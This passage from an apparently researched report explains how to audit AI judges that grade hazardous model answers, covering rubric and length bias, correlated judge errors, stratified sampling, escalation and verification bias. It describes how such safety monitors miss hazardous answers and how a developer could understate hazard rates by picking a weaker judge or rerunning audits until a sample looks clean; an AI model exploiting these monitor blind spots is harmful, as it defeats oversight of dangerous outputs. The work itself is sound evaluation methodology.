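The keyword rubric also gave low scores to answers known to be correct. Kaunismaa and colleagues took detailed, expert-checked procedures for harmless syntheses from a chemistry journal and graded them alongside answers from two models. The published procedures contained about 40% of the rubric's terms, no more than the answers from Llama, the weaker model, while Claude's answers contained 82%. The comparison grader ranked the published procedures first, with a score of 4.6 out of 8, against 2.6 for Claude and 0.8 for Llama.

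The team had built the rubric from other models' answers, which probably explains the result, because the rubric rewarded answers that used the same vocabulary and approach. On hazardous material, such a rubric may flag a wrong answer that has the right words and miss a correct one that reaches the goal by another route. Experts who write the list themselves could include terms for several valid routes, but counting terms still cannot detect steps in an impossible order.

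Rubrics that give judges more discretion can have a similar fault. *NoeVera* (2026), which describes an AI system that connects scientific knowledge with experiments, used two judges from different model families. When the team reviewed its rubrics, it removed six items that gave credit for using a tool rather than for using the evidence correctly.

### Length and fluency

The 72% agreement that Kaunismaa and colleagues found for the length rule may reflect a real difference in quality, since a complete procedure takes more words than a vague one. Or the experts may have favored length. Either way, a grader that rewards length will look fairly accurate on answers where length and quality go together, but will fail on answers where they don't, such as the fluent but wrong ones that a damaged model can produce.

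Both chemistry graders were open to this error. A longer answer has more chances to include the listed terms, and the comparison grader treated longer answers as more detailed. The team asked the models for answers of about the same length and discarded those that were much too long or short. This makes comparisons between models fairer, but a developer who wants to know what a misuser would receive needs the answers as the model would normally write them.

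The alternative is to correct the scores afterward. *NoeVera* fitted a statistical model of score against length and estimated what each system would have scored with answers of 1,240 words. The correction changed scores by less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 and did not affect the rankings. Length and score were weakly correlated, at 0.15 and 0.18 on two groups of tasks. If length had mattered more, such a correction could also have removed real differences in quality.

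A good rubric may explain the weak effect of length. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found no length bias when judges marked exam answers with a rubric that included the official answer. The choice of judge explained only 0.2% of the variation in scores, and small judges gave the same marks as the most expensive ones. Without the rubric, scores rose and the judges agreed less. No person graded these answers, so the study shows that judges with a rubric agree with one another, but not whether experts would agree with them.

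The most direct test for length bias is to compare each answer's length with the gap between the judge's score and the expert's. If the judge scores long answers higher than the expert does, and short answers lower, it is giving length too much weight. The same comparison works for other signs of fluency, such as headings and numbered steps.

### Errors that several judges share

Some teams use several judges to reduce the effect of any one judge's bias. This works for errors that differ between judges, such as a judge's preference for models from its own family. Jin and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini scored harmful answers from GPT models 7.9 points higher than five other judges did on average, while for other model families the difference was between 1.4 and 2.6 points.

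Averaging does not remove an error that all the judges make. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured how strongly judges' errors are correlated, using pairs of answers in which one is known to be better. A correlation of 0 means that one judge's errors reveal nothing about another's, and a correlation of 1 means that they always err together. The correlation was 0.42 between frontier judges from different companies, about the same as between different Gemini models (0.40). It was 0.07 between a frontier judge and an open-weight one. The frontier judges were more accurate than the open-weight ones on this general test, but much of their advantage disappeared on a set of answers about safety.

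Three frontier judges that agree on an answer therefore provide less evidence than three independent graders would. The figures in *NoeVera* may show this effect. On one group of tasks, its two judges had a rank correlation of 0.88 with each other, while Krippendorff's alpha between the judges and the human graders was 0.78, though the two statistics are not strictly comparable. An open-weight judge would make some errors that the frontier judges do not share, but it might also make more errors overall. If every judge has learned the same wrong fact about a hazardous subject, only an expert who reads the answer will catch the error.

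## Which answers should the experts read?

Which answers the experts should read depends on whether the developer wants to correct as many wrong grades as possible or estimate the hazardous-answer rate. In the invented test, 475 of the 875 flags are false and the judge misses 100 hazardous answers. If the experts used all 400 readings on flagged answers, they would correct about 217 grades, compared with about 23 if they read 400 answers drawn at random. But the random sample would give a fair estimate of the rate, usually within about two percentage points, while reading only flagged answers would give no information about the misses.

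### Correcting individual grades

A developer who wants to correct grades should send experts first to the answers most likely to be wrong. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, compared ways of ranking 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims, half of which contained planted errors. A reviewer who can check only 144 answers must leave at least 60% of the wrong ones unread, however good the ranking. Ranking by likelihood of error left 60.5% of them unread, so a better error detector could hardly have helped. Another ranking also counted how serious each kind of error was and how easily the evidence could settle it. It reached about as many wrong answers, but the evidence was enough to repair about 102 of them, compared with 43 under the simpler ranking.

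That gain meant leaving some serious errors unread. The new ranking left out every answer that overstated the scope of a claim, because the evidence seldom pointed to one clear correction. Weighted by severity, more error stayed unread than before. Grading hazardous answers could go wrong in the same way if experts take the answers they can settle in two minutes, because the judge's grade would then stand on the long technical answers where it is least reliable. Park and colleagues also used no human reviewers; a program decided which errors counted as repaired.

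### Why every answer needs a chance of being read

To estimate the hazardous-answer rate, the developer needs to give every answer a chance of being read that is above zero, and to record that chance. If experts read one in 33 unflagged answers at random, each answer they read represents 33. A ranked queue cannot provide this estimate because answers below the cut-off have no chance of being read, so the developer can only assume that the judge graded them correctly. If experts pick whatever looks interesting, the chances are unknown, and the developer cannot tell how many answers each reading represents.

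Simple random sampling is the simplest way to meet this condition. Every answer has a 4% chance of being read, so each one read represents 25, and the hazardous share of the sample directly estimates the hazardous rate. The sample also gives fair estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity. The standard error of the estimated rate, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the truth due to random sampling, is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 400), or about 1.1 percentage points. The method is inefficient because about 365 of the 400 readings go to unflagged answers, of which only about four are hazardous.

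### Sampling within strata

The judge's verdicts can reduce that waste without introducing bias. The developer divides the answers into flagged and unflagged strata, draws a random sample from each, and weights each sample by the size of its stratum:

estimated rate = *W*₁*p*₁ + *W*₂*p*₂

*W*₁ and *W*₂ are the shares of all answers that are flagged (0.0875) and unflagged (0.9125), and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the hazardous shares that the experts find in the two samples. Suppose the experts find 58 hazardous answers among 126 flagged ones and three among 274 unflagged ones. The estimate, *W*₁*p*₁ + *W*₂*p*₂, is 0.0875 × 0.460 + 0.9125 × 0.011, or 5.0%. Without the weights, the developer would report 61 hazardous answers out of 400, or 15%.

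The weights are correct for any split of the readings, so the developer can choose the split that gives the smallest standard error. The squared standard error, or variance, is

*W*₁²*S*₁²/*n*₁ + *W*₂²*S*₂²/*n*₂

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of readings and *S* measures how mixed a stratum is. For yes-or-no grades *S* = √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is largest when half the answers are hazardous and zero when all or none are. One extra reading in a stratum lowers its part of the variance by about *W*²*S*²/*n*². At the best split this saving is the same in both strata, because otherwise the developer could gain by moving a reading from one to the other. It follows that *n* must be proportional to *W* × *S*. Statisticians call this rule Neyman allocation.

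In the invented test, *W* × *S* is 0.0875 × 0.498 = 0.0436 for flagged answers and 0.9125 × 0.104 = 0.0950 for unflagged ones. Flagged answers therefore get 126 of the 400 readings (31%), and unflagged answers get 274. The standard error is (0.0436 + 0.0950) / √400, or about 0.7 points. Simple random sampling would need about 990 readings to reach the same standard error. The table compares this split with others.

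| Design | Flagged answers read | Unflagged answers read | Standard error (points) | Random readings of equal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | about 35 | about 365 | 1.09 | 400 |
| Proportional | 35 | 365 | 0.89 | 600 |
| Equal | 200 | 200 | 0.74 | 870 |
| Neyman | 126 | 274 | 0.69 | 990 |
| Mostly flagged | 350 | 50 | 1.36 | 260 |

Proportional sampling gives each stratum the same share of the readings as it has of all answers. It beats simple random sampling because the number of flagged answers in the sample no longer varies by chance. In the last row, too many readings go to answers the judge flagged. Only 50 go to unflagged answers, so each of those represents more than 180 answers, and the estimate is worse than one from a simple random sample.

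### When unequal allocation hurts

To calculate the Neyman split, the developer needs to know how mixed each stratum is, which is partly what the audit is meant to find out. A wrong guess can make the estimate less precise than it would be without strata. For example, if the developer assumed that only one unflagged answer in 10,000 was hazardous when the truth was about one in 91, the formula would assign just 69 readings to the unflagged answers, and the standard error would be 1.17 points.

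Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, found the same danger in real data. They used three sets of human preferences between chatbot answers and 1,000 answers from each of 19 question-answering systems, all of which people had already graded. They hid the human grades, revealed only those selected by a sampling plan, and compared the resulting estimate with the average of all the grades. In the main comparisons, they revealed a quarter of the grades and sorted the answers into ten bins by the judge's score.

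Sorting answers into bins by the judge's score reliably reduced error. On the preference sets, sampling without the bins gave a mean squared error 7% to 62% higher than proportional sampling within them. Using the scores again to correct the estimate after sampling added little, because the bins had already captured most of what the scores could contribute. Even the best fixed linear correction, which can't be calculated without all the human grades, lowered the error by only a further 1.00–5.27%.

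Unequal allocation had larger and less predictable effects. Liu and colleagues set each bin's quota of human readings from the uncertainty in the judge's own scores. This lowered the error for 13 of the 19 question-answering systems, but the change in error ranged from a cut of about half to an increase of 72%. In the worst case, the judge gave nearly perfect scores to a bin in which people rejected 23% of the answers. Because the scores showed little uncertainty, the bin's quota fell from 25 readings to five.

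They therefore recommend that a team with no relevant past grades start with proportional sampling within score strata. When hazardous answers are rare, there is a good case for sampling flagged answers at a somewhat higher rate, because a flagged pile that is nearly half hazardous is far more mixed than an unflagged pile that is about 1% hazardous. The developer can still guard against the error that Liu and colleagues observed by assigning more readings to the unflagged answers than the formula does. Splitting the 400 readings into 100 flagged and 300 unflagged raises the standard error only from 0.69 to 0.70.

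Another option is to use some readings for a pilot and set the remaining quotas from its results. For the question-answering systems, pilot-based quotas did worse than quotas based on the scores alone in all 19 cases. Averaging the two sets of quotas did better than the scores alone in 17 cases, but in only one of the eight comparisons on preference data. It also made the uncertainty harder to report, because intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 88% to 94% of the time. This was partly because the pilot's results influenced how much weight its own readings received.

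A design that estimates each system's rate more precisely can be worse at identifying the best system, which matters to a developer choosing between safeguards. With 100 human grades per system, the unequal quotas led to the wrong winner in 14% of trials, compared with 10% for proportional quotas.

### How much the gain is worth

*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Martinon, Merad and Raki, 2026) presents GLIDE, an open-source library that draws random, stratified and other samples and combines the expert grades with the judge's. The team tested it on R-Judge, a set of 568 conversations between users and AI agents, each with an expert verdict on whether the agent behaved unsafely. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked about 65% of the conversations as unsafe, while the experts marked about 52%. The team then ran the test 1,000 times, keeping only 100 expert verdicts each time.

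With simple random sampling, combining the 100 verdicts with the judge's grades gave an estimate about as precise as 143 verdicts alone would. Neyman allocation across five fields of use, such as finance and programming, raised this figure to about 157. The increase from 100 to 157 includes the effect of combining the grades, which is a separate step from choosing the sample.

The invented judge is about as good as the one on R-Judge, with a correlation with the experts of 0.58 compared with 0.59. Proportional sampling makes its 400 readings worth about 600, the same gain as on R-Judge. The further rise to 990 depends on hazardous answers being rare and concentrated in a small flagged pile. R-Judge had no such pile because about half of its conversations were unsafe. A developer can expect the larger gain only where an attack has restored little of the hazardous knowledge.

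Rare answers also make the uncertainty hard to estimate. Martinon and colleagues suggest collecting at least 50 expert grades per stratum before using the usual formula for a confidence interval. In the invented test, the 274 unflagged readings exceed that minimum but should turn up only about three misses, and there is a 5% chance they turn up none. The developer would then estimate a rate of about 4.0%, with an interval of roughly 3.2% to 4.8%, which excludes the true 5%. Liu and colleagues saw similar failures. For one system, with quotas set from the scores, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 86% of the time.

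### Borderline answers

Some teams send experts the answers that the judge scored close to its threshold. This is a good way to correct grades, since a judge that is usually off by about a point will make many of its mistakes there. Suppose the invented judge scored 500 unflagged answers just below its threshold, and 40 of the 100 misses were among them. Experts who read 400 of those answers would find about 32 misses, compared with about four in 400 unflagged answers drawn at random.

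They would never find the other 60. A judge that does not recognize an unusual but workable answer may score it far below the threshold. The judge's threshold is also not always where the experts would put it. The judge that Jin and colleagues tested gave harmful answers much higher scores than the experts did, so answers close to a cut-off on its scale would not be the ones that the experts found borderline.

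Borderline answers can instead form a separate stratum, with a higher chance of being read. With three strata, the Neyman split would be 135 flagged, 42 borderline and 223 other unflagged answers. The standard error would fall only from 0.69 to 0.64 points, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the large group of answers that look harmless.

### Answers on which judges disagree

Disagreement between several judges is another sign that a grade may be wrong. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine models from seven families, which judged whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. The judges disagreed on 681 pairs, and their majority verdict was wrong on 37% of those. They were unanimous on the other 319 and wrong on 29 (9%).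 Experts who read only the pairs the judges disagreed on would have read two-thirds of the pairs and seen about nine in ten of the panel's errors, missing the 29 unanimous ones.

If the judges had made their mistakes independently, Kohli calculates, the unanimous verdicts would have been wrong only about 0.02% of the time. The gap arises because judges make the same mistakes on the same items. A standard formula converts this overlap into a number of independent votes:

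effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

where *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel is worth 2.2 votes. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only about 2.6. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. The sample deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, but the overlap remained when Kohli looked only at the easy ones.

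Shared errors may be a bigger problem for the strongest judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports that GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91–93% of general comparisons, but made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and 0.60 on a set of answers about safety, where the majority of the three was right only 68% of the time. A more varied panel did slightly better on that set. Adding weaker open-weight judges to six frontier models raised majority accuracy from 67% to 71%.

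In the invented test, two judges each miss 20% of the 500 hazardous answers. If their errors were independent, both would miss about 20 of the same answers. With a correlation of 0.56, both would miss about 65 of the same answers. If a developer sent experts only the answers on which the judges disagreed, the experts would read none of those 65, and the developer would count them all as harmless. The remedy is to treat the answers on which the judges agree as another stratum and send experts a random sample from it. Disagreements can still get more readings per answer, since they contain more errors.

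### Escalation when the judge is unsure

A judge can also report its confidence in each grade, so that a stronger judge or a person takes over when confidence is low. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) turns this idea into a procedure with a statistical guarantee for comparisons between two answers, such as two summaries of the same text. It uses about 500 human preferences to set the confidence threshold. The procedure starts with a very high threshold and lowers it step by step. At each step, it uses the human preferences to calculate a cautious upper limit on how often the judge disagrees with people when its confidence is above the threshold, and it stops before that limit exceeds the target. Comparisons below the threshold pass to a stronger model, and if no model is confident enough, they get no automatic verdict.

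On summaries, with a target of 90% agreement, the cautious procedure met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. With GPT-4 as the judge, choosing the lowest threshold that seemed to meet the target on the same preferences succeeded in less than half of the splits. Accepting every verdict to which GPT-4 assigned 90% confidence succeeded in only 42%. The judges were overconfident, and Jung and colleagues partly corrected this by prompting each judge several times with examples from different human graders and measuring how far the verdicts agreed.

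The number of human grades this method needs is a serious obstacle for an audit of hazardous answers. On summaries, the automatic verdicts covered only 56% of the comparisons. At the same rate, about 4,400 of the 10,000 invented answers would be left for experts who can read 400. The 500 human grades used to set the threshold would exceed that limit on their own.

The guarantee also limits the wrong quantity, the judge's error rate on the answers it keeps. Like percent agreement, this rate can be misleading when hazardous answers are rare, because a judge can miss many of them and still score well. With a target of 90%, the procedure would let the invented judge keep every answer, leaving all 100 misses uncorrected, and it would also pass a judge that never flagged anything.

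Experts are most needed when developers have no verified reference answer, which is often the case for hazardous questions. A judge's confidence may be least useful there. According to *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), every judge tested on prose without a reference answer did little better than chance and was still confident. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a judge that searches the web when it is unsure and flags the answer for human review only if it is still unsure after the search. This should reduce escalations, but it cannot help with a wrong answer if the judge is confident enough to skip the search.

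The developer can also replace the cut-off with a chance of reading each answer that is higher for uncertain grades and small for confident ones. Statisticians call this active sampling. On R-Judge it made 100 expert verdicts worth about 148, slightly fewer than stratification did. Liu and colleagues found that one such method beat uniform sampling for 18 of 19 systems, but beat proportional sampling within score strata for only four. Because it fixed only the expected number of readings, it also exceeded the planned number in about 48% of runs. For a team limited to 400 readings, strata are simpler and usually as good.

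### Limiting misses directly

A better goal for escalation is to limit the share of hazardous answers that experts never see. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) sets a similar goal for AI-written mathematical proofs, where few proofs are valid and experts can check only a small number. Its method limits the share of valid proofs that the automatic filter may reject, then rejects as many invalid ones as it can. In a hazard audit, the hazardous answers are the rare ones, so the limit applies to the share of them that the filter misses.

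Their formula for the expert's workload carries over directly. If *p* is the hazardous-answer rate, the number of flagged answers an expert must read to find one hazardous answer is

1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − specificity) / (*p* × sensitivity)

With the invented judge, experts read 2.2 flagged answers for each hazardous one they find. With a judge that catches 95% of hazardous answers but also flags 20% of the others, they read 5. If only 1% of answers were hazardous instead of 5%, they would read 7.2 with the invented judge. Missing fewer hazardous answers therefore requires more reading, and the amount of reading for each one found rises steeply as they become rarer.

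Nie and colleagues try to reduce how much experts have to read by using a better filter. Their system, OSVerify, uses a model to search a proof, whole and in parts, for possible errors. The model then checks each suspected error several times to decide whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. OSVerify cut the number of invalid proofs that experts had to read by 46% on average, compared with taking repeated votes on whole proofs at the same low rate of rejecting valid ones. Training the checking step raised the cut to 57%. With a 5% limit on rejected valid proofs and a relatively weak model, the trained system filtered out 90% of invalid solutions to competition problems but only 62% of those to research-level problems.

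Model judges are known to sometimes object to correct content in hazardous science, and the separate check addresses this. But a hazard audit that copied the method would produce a list of the errors in each hazardous answer, and that list would need the same protection as the answers.

Setting the limit also requires known hazardous answers. Nie and colleagues chose their thresholds on benchmarks with known solutions. To show with 95% confidence that a judge misses fewer than 5% of hazardous answers, a developer needs at least 59 of them, and the judge must catch them all. Finding 59 by random sampling in the invented test would take about 1,180 readings, nearly three times the budget. Earlier audits might supply some, but a threshold set on answers from one attack may not hold for another. Experts therefore still need to read a separate random sample of the unflagged answers.

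### From a random audit to a targeted review

An audit can serve both aims if the random sample comes first. Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) did this in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, where they used GPT-5 to judge whether the output of a language model trained on real patients' notes revealed sensitive diagnoses, such as HIV or depression. One of the researchers graded a random sample of 300 outputs, 50 for each of six diagnoses, without seeing the judge's verdicts.

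The researcher and the judge agreed on 85% of the outputs, with a kappa of 0.72. The errors that mattered were all false alarms. Of the 51 outputs in which the judge found a disclosed diagnosis, 19 disclosed nothing, and the researcher found no disclosure that the judge had missed. In 15 of the 19 false alarms, the judge had relied only on symptoms in the text, with no named diagnosis or medication. Such verdicts were right in only three of 18 cases, while the judge's other positive verdicts were right in 29 of 33.

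A random sample of 300 had shown that errors were concentrated in positive verdicts that rested on symptoms alone, so the team reviewed every such verdict. They changed 890 of the 1,084 on the model's outputs to negative, or 82%, close to the 83% error rate in the sample. They also changed 118 of 186 such labels in the patient records that served as the correct answers.

The finding of no misses is weaker. The sample contained only 32 true disclosures, so the judge's real sensitivity could be as low as about 89%. All 300 outputs also came from one type of prompt, and the judge may make different errors on other types. The targeted review could not correct any misses, because it covered only positive verdicts.

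The hypothetical developer could follow the same order. Using 300 readings for a stratified random sample would give a standard error of about 0.8 points instead of 0.7, and would leave 100 readings for a type of error the sample exposed. If the experts read every answer of that type, the developer can treat those answers as a separate stratum with no sampling error. If they read only some, chosen by hand, the developer can use the readings to correct those grades but not to estimate the rate.

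## What goes wrong if experts read only the answers the judge has flagged?

Nearly half of the flagged answers in the invented test are hazardous, which makes them the obvious ones to send to experts, but experts who read only those never see the hazardous answers the judge missed. Suppose the developer pays for more reading and has experts read all 875 flagged answers, which takes about 146 hours. They confirm 400 as hazardous and reject 475. The developer reports 400 hazardous answers in 10,000, a rate of 4%. The true rate is 5%, because the judge missed another 100.

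The same data make the judge look perfect. The experts know only about hazardous answers the judge flagged, so its measured sensitivity is 400 out of 400. The usual confidence interval puts the rate of hazardous answers between 3.6% and 4.4%, which excludes the true rate, because the interval accounts only for chance in sampling. A second expert opinion on every flagged answer would make the 400 more certain but leave the 100 misses unread.

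If the experts grade correctly, the reported rate is the true rate multiplied by the judge's sensitivity, here 5% × 0.80 = 4%. A developer could therefore lower its reported rate by choosing a judge that misses more hazardous answers. With a judge that caught only 60% of them, the reported rate for the same 10,000 answers would be 3%, and the experts would probably have less to read.

### False differences between safeguards

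Comparisons between safeguards can mislead if the judge's sensitivity varies. Suppose two safeguards each have a true rate of 10%, and the judge catches 90% of the hazardous answers from the first and 60% of those from the second. The reported rates are 9% and 6%, so the second safeguard appears to be a third better. If the judge had the same sensitivity everywhere, every reported rate would shrink by the same factor and comparisons would still be fair.

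The bias can also reverse the ranking of the two safeguards. If the second safeguard's true rate were 14%, its reported rate would be 8.4%, still below the first one's 9%. It would look safer than the first as long as its true rate stayed below 15%.

Such differences in sensitivity are plausible, because judges tend to give higher scores to answers that are long, fluent and use familiar vocabulary. One safeguard might leave an attacked model writing terse or clumsy answers that a judge scores too low but a knowledgeable reader could still use. Experts would miss this even if they read every flagged answer from both models.

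### The same mistake in medicine

Medical researchers described this problem decades ago. A definitive test such as a biopsy is invasive or expensive, so doctors mostly give it to people whose first, simpler test was positive. Ransohoff and Feinstein called the resulting error "work-up bias" in 1978. Begg and Greenes called it "verification bias" in 1983 and published a method to correct for it. Broemeling's *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* (2011) reports that Greenes and Begg reviewed 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 and found unrecognized verification bias in 26% of them. Another review found it in 31 of 33 studies of tests for coronary artery disease.

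The bias raises apparent sensitivity and lowers apparent specificity. Alonzo (2014), in *Verification Bias*, imagines 1,000 people, 100 of them ill. A test catches 80 of the ill and gives false alarms for 90 of the 900 healthy people. Everyone who tests positive gets the definitive test, but only one in ten of those who test negative does. The definitive test finds 80 ill people among the positives and two among the negatives, so sensitivity appears to be 80 out of 82, or 98%, when it is really 80%. Specificity appears to be 47% instead of 90%, because the calculation leaves out most of the healthy people who tested negative.

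In the extreme case, experts read only flagged answers. All 475 harmless answers they read are then false flags, so the judge's specificity appears to be zero. A developer who believed these figures would think that the judge missed nothing and raised far too many false alarms. The developer would naturally make the judge flag fewer answers, which would cause it to miss more hazardous ones.

Reading only the flagged answers does not distort the share of flags that are correct. In Alonzo's example that share is 47% with or without the missing tests, and in the invented test it is correctly calculated as 400 out of 875, or 46%. De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011), in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, add the condition that only the first test's result may decide who gets the definitive test. If experts read only the most alarming flagged answers, the share they confirmed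 would be too high.

### What flagged answers can establish alone

If experts read no unflagged answers, the developer can still calculate the lowest and highest rates of hazardous answers that fit the grades. The lower bound counts every unread answer as harmless, and the upper bound counts them all as hazardous. Choi and colleagues give the general formula for these bounds in audits of AI outputs. In the invented test, the rate could be anywhere from 4% to 95.25%. The experts' grades don't rule out the upper figure, though few people would believe it. The judge's sensitivity could be anywhere from 4.2% to 100%.

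Kosinski and Barnhart worked out the equivalent for medical tests in *A global sensitivity analysis of performance of a medical diagnostic test* (2003). They found every pair of sensitivity and specificity values that fits the data and called this set the "test ignorance region". The uncorrected figures can fall outside it, and are then impossible. The invented judge's apparent scores are an example, because if its sensitivity were 100%, all 9,125 unflagged answers would be harmless and its specificity would be about 95%, not zero.

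The developer can narrow the range by assuming that the judge catches at least a certain share of hazardous answers. If earlier audits suggested a share of at least 60%, the rate of hazardous answers would be at most 6.7%. But those audits covered other answers, so the assumption may fail on a new attack.

Adding a second judge does not solve the problem, because experts would still not read the hazardous answers that both judges miss. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* gives a made-up example in which 82 patients have both a CT and an MRI scan for lung cancer. The 61 patients with at least one positive scan get a biopsy, and the 21 with two negative scans do not. Nobody knows how many of those 21 have cancer, so neither the true positive rate nor the false positive rate can be estimated.

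Some teams might reserve the experts for flagged answers and give the unflagged ones to a cheaper checker, such as a stronger model or a non-expert. De Groot and colleagues describe a medical study that used a similar design and made the mistake of treating both kinds of check as equally reliable. It tested whether a simple elbow movement could rule out a fracture. Patients who failed the movement test had an X-ray, and most who passed had a follow-up telephone call. But 181 patients who passed also had an X-ray, and De Groot and colleagues used their results to recalculate the test's accuracy. The share of passing patients without a fracture then fell below the desired 97%. They recommend reporting results separately for each kind of check.

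### Correcting the estimate with unflagged readings

The remedy is to have experts read some unflagged answers too. The Begg–Greenes correction assumes that the unread answers in each pile are like the ones experts have read from it. It estimates sensitivity as

*Fa* / (*Fa* + *Ub*)

where *F* and *U* are the numbers of flagged and unflagged answers, and *a* and *b* are the shares of each that experts grade as hazardous among those they read.

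Suppose the experts read the 875 flagged answers and then 300 randomly chosen unflagged ones, and find three misses. *Fa* is 400 and *Ub* is 9,125 × 3/300, or about 91. The judge's estimated sensitivity is 400 / 491, or 81%, close to the true 80%. Without the correction, the same readings would give 400 / 403, or 99%. The estimated hazardous-answer rate is 491 in 10,000, or 4.9%, and the corrected specificity is 95%. The developer could use the corrected error rates to adjust the judge's grades on answers that no expert has read, as the Rogan–Gladen correction does.

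*Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025) treats the unverified cases as missing data, and the correction works only if certain assumptions about why they are missing hold. Alonzo applies it to a study of 487 patients who had a heart scan during stress. Only 78 of them had the definitive test, an X-ray of the heart's arteries. The scan's apparent sensitivity was 74%, and the corrected figure was 24%.

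The corrected figure may be much too low. Of the 28 patients with a normal scan who had the definitive test, 15 had heart disease. Doctors probably ordered the test because something else worried them, which would make these patients untypical of the other 379 with normal scans. The experts' sample would be skewed in the same way if they chose unflagged answers that looked suspicious. If this made them five times as likely to pick a hazardous answer as a harmless one, they would find about 16 misses in 300 readings. The correction would then estimate 480 misses instead of the actual 100, and a rate of 8.8%.

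De Groot and colleagues point out that this assumption cannot be tested from the data, because testing it would require the missing results. If experts read a random sample of the unflagged answers, the assumption holds by design. Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, likewise recommend giving the definitive test to a random share of people with negative results.

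Data from a prostate cancer study show what happens when almost no one who tests negative is checked. Of 403 men who took three screening tests, 221 were negative on all three. Only one of those 221 had a biopsy, which he was given because a computer program had spotted something on his scan. The Begg–Greenes calculation used his result to represent the other 220. The corrected sensitivities were close to the uncorrected ones, but with only one biopsy behind them, this is weak evidence that the tests missed few cancers.

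### Why the correction fails when misses are few

Even with a random sample, the corrected sensitivity depends on a few answers. Each miss that experts find in a sample of 300 represents about 30 misses among all the unflagged answers. The table shows what the developer would conclude from different numbers of misses, and how likely each number is when the judge has actually missed 100.

| Misses found in 300 readings | Chance of this result | Estimated sensitivity | Estimated hazardous-answer rate |
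|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 100% | 4.0% |
| 1 | 12% | 93% | 4.3% |
| 2 | 20% | 87% | 4.6% |
| 3 | 23% | 81% | 4.9% |
| 4 | 19% | 77% | 5.2% |
| 5 | 12% | 72% | 5.5% |

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, measured this instability by simulation. They created 5,000 artificial patients, 10% of them ill, and gave each a test score. They measured the test's quality by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen ill patient scores higher than a healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, and they set the true value at 0.75. They then hid the true diagnosis of about 90% of the patients, mostly those with low scores, applied the correction, and repeated the process 2,000 times.

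The corrected AUC was right on average, at 0.758, but the middle 95% of runs ranged from 0.577 to 0.860. According to the paper, such a study was about as precise as one with only 100 patients whose diagnoses were all known. The 95% intervals contained the true value in only 77% of runs.

Revealing the diagnoses of 60% of patients narrowed the range to 0.713–0.786. But the number of misses found mattered more than the number of patients checked. When Cronin and Vickers revealed 60% and took almost all of them from the higher scorers, 98% of runs had no misses among the lowest-scoring fifth of patients, and the intervals contained the true value only 67% of the time.

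The intervals came from bootstrapping, which draws many new samples from the data already collected. If the data contain no misses, the new samples can't contain any either, so the method gives a sensitivity of 100% with no uncertainty. One published example is a study of a test for the virus that causes cervical cancer. Of its 435 participants, 122 had the definitive examination, and the corrected sensitivity was 100%, but one miss would have reduced it to 70%.

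A safer interval can be calculated from the count of misses. For three misses in 300 readings, an exact calculation gives a 95% range of about 0.2% to 2.9% for the hazardous share of the unflagged pile. That is 19 to 264 misses, which puts the judge's sensitivity between 60% and 95% and the hazardous-answer rate between 4.2% and 6.6%. A developer who wants a narrower range needs experts to read more unflagged answers.

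### What it means to find no misses

Even when experts find no misses in a random sample of 300 unflagged answers, there may be some among the rest. If a share *q* of the unflagged answers were hazardous, the chance that all 300 were harmless would be (1 − *q*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *q* is just under 1%. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that no more than about 91 of the 9,125 unflagged answers are hazardous. The hazardous-answer rate would then be between 4.0% and 4.9%, and the judge's sensitivity at least 81%.

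In the invented test this conclusion would be slightly wrong, because the judge missed 100 hazardous answers. About one audit in 29 would reach it by chance. To show that the judge missed no more than ten, the developer would need experts to read about 2,700 answers in a row and find them all harmless.

Repeating the check weakens it. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) describes a similar rule in legal work, "accept on zero", in which reviewers sample the documents they have not read and stop if the sample contains nothing relevant. Otherwise, they retrain the software, carry on and test again later. The process is more likely to stop when a lucky sample makes the result look better than it is. If a developer adjusted the judge's prompt after each failed audit without improving the judge, and drew 300 new answers each time, the chance of a clean sample would be 3% on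 the first attempt, and the chance of at least one within ten attempts would be 30%. Developers who use this rule should report how many times they ran the test.

### Sampling the discard pile in lawsuits

Lawyers need this check because one side in a lawsuit often has to give the other its relevant documents, and software selects which ones people should read. The documents it rejects are called the "null set". *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) defines elusion as the proportion of relevant documents in this unreviewed pile. Here, that is the share of unflagged answers that are hazardous. Lawyers estimate elusion by reading a random sample of the pile. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, from ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, reports that this is becoming the industry's preferred check.

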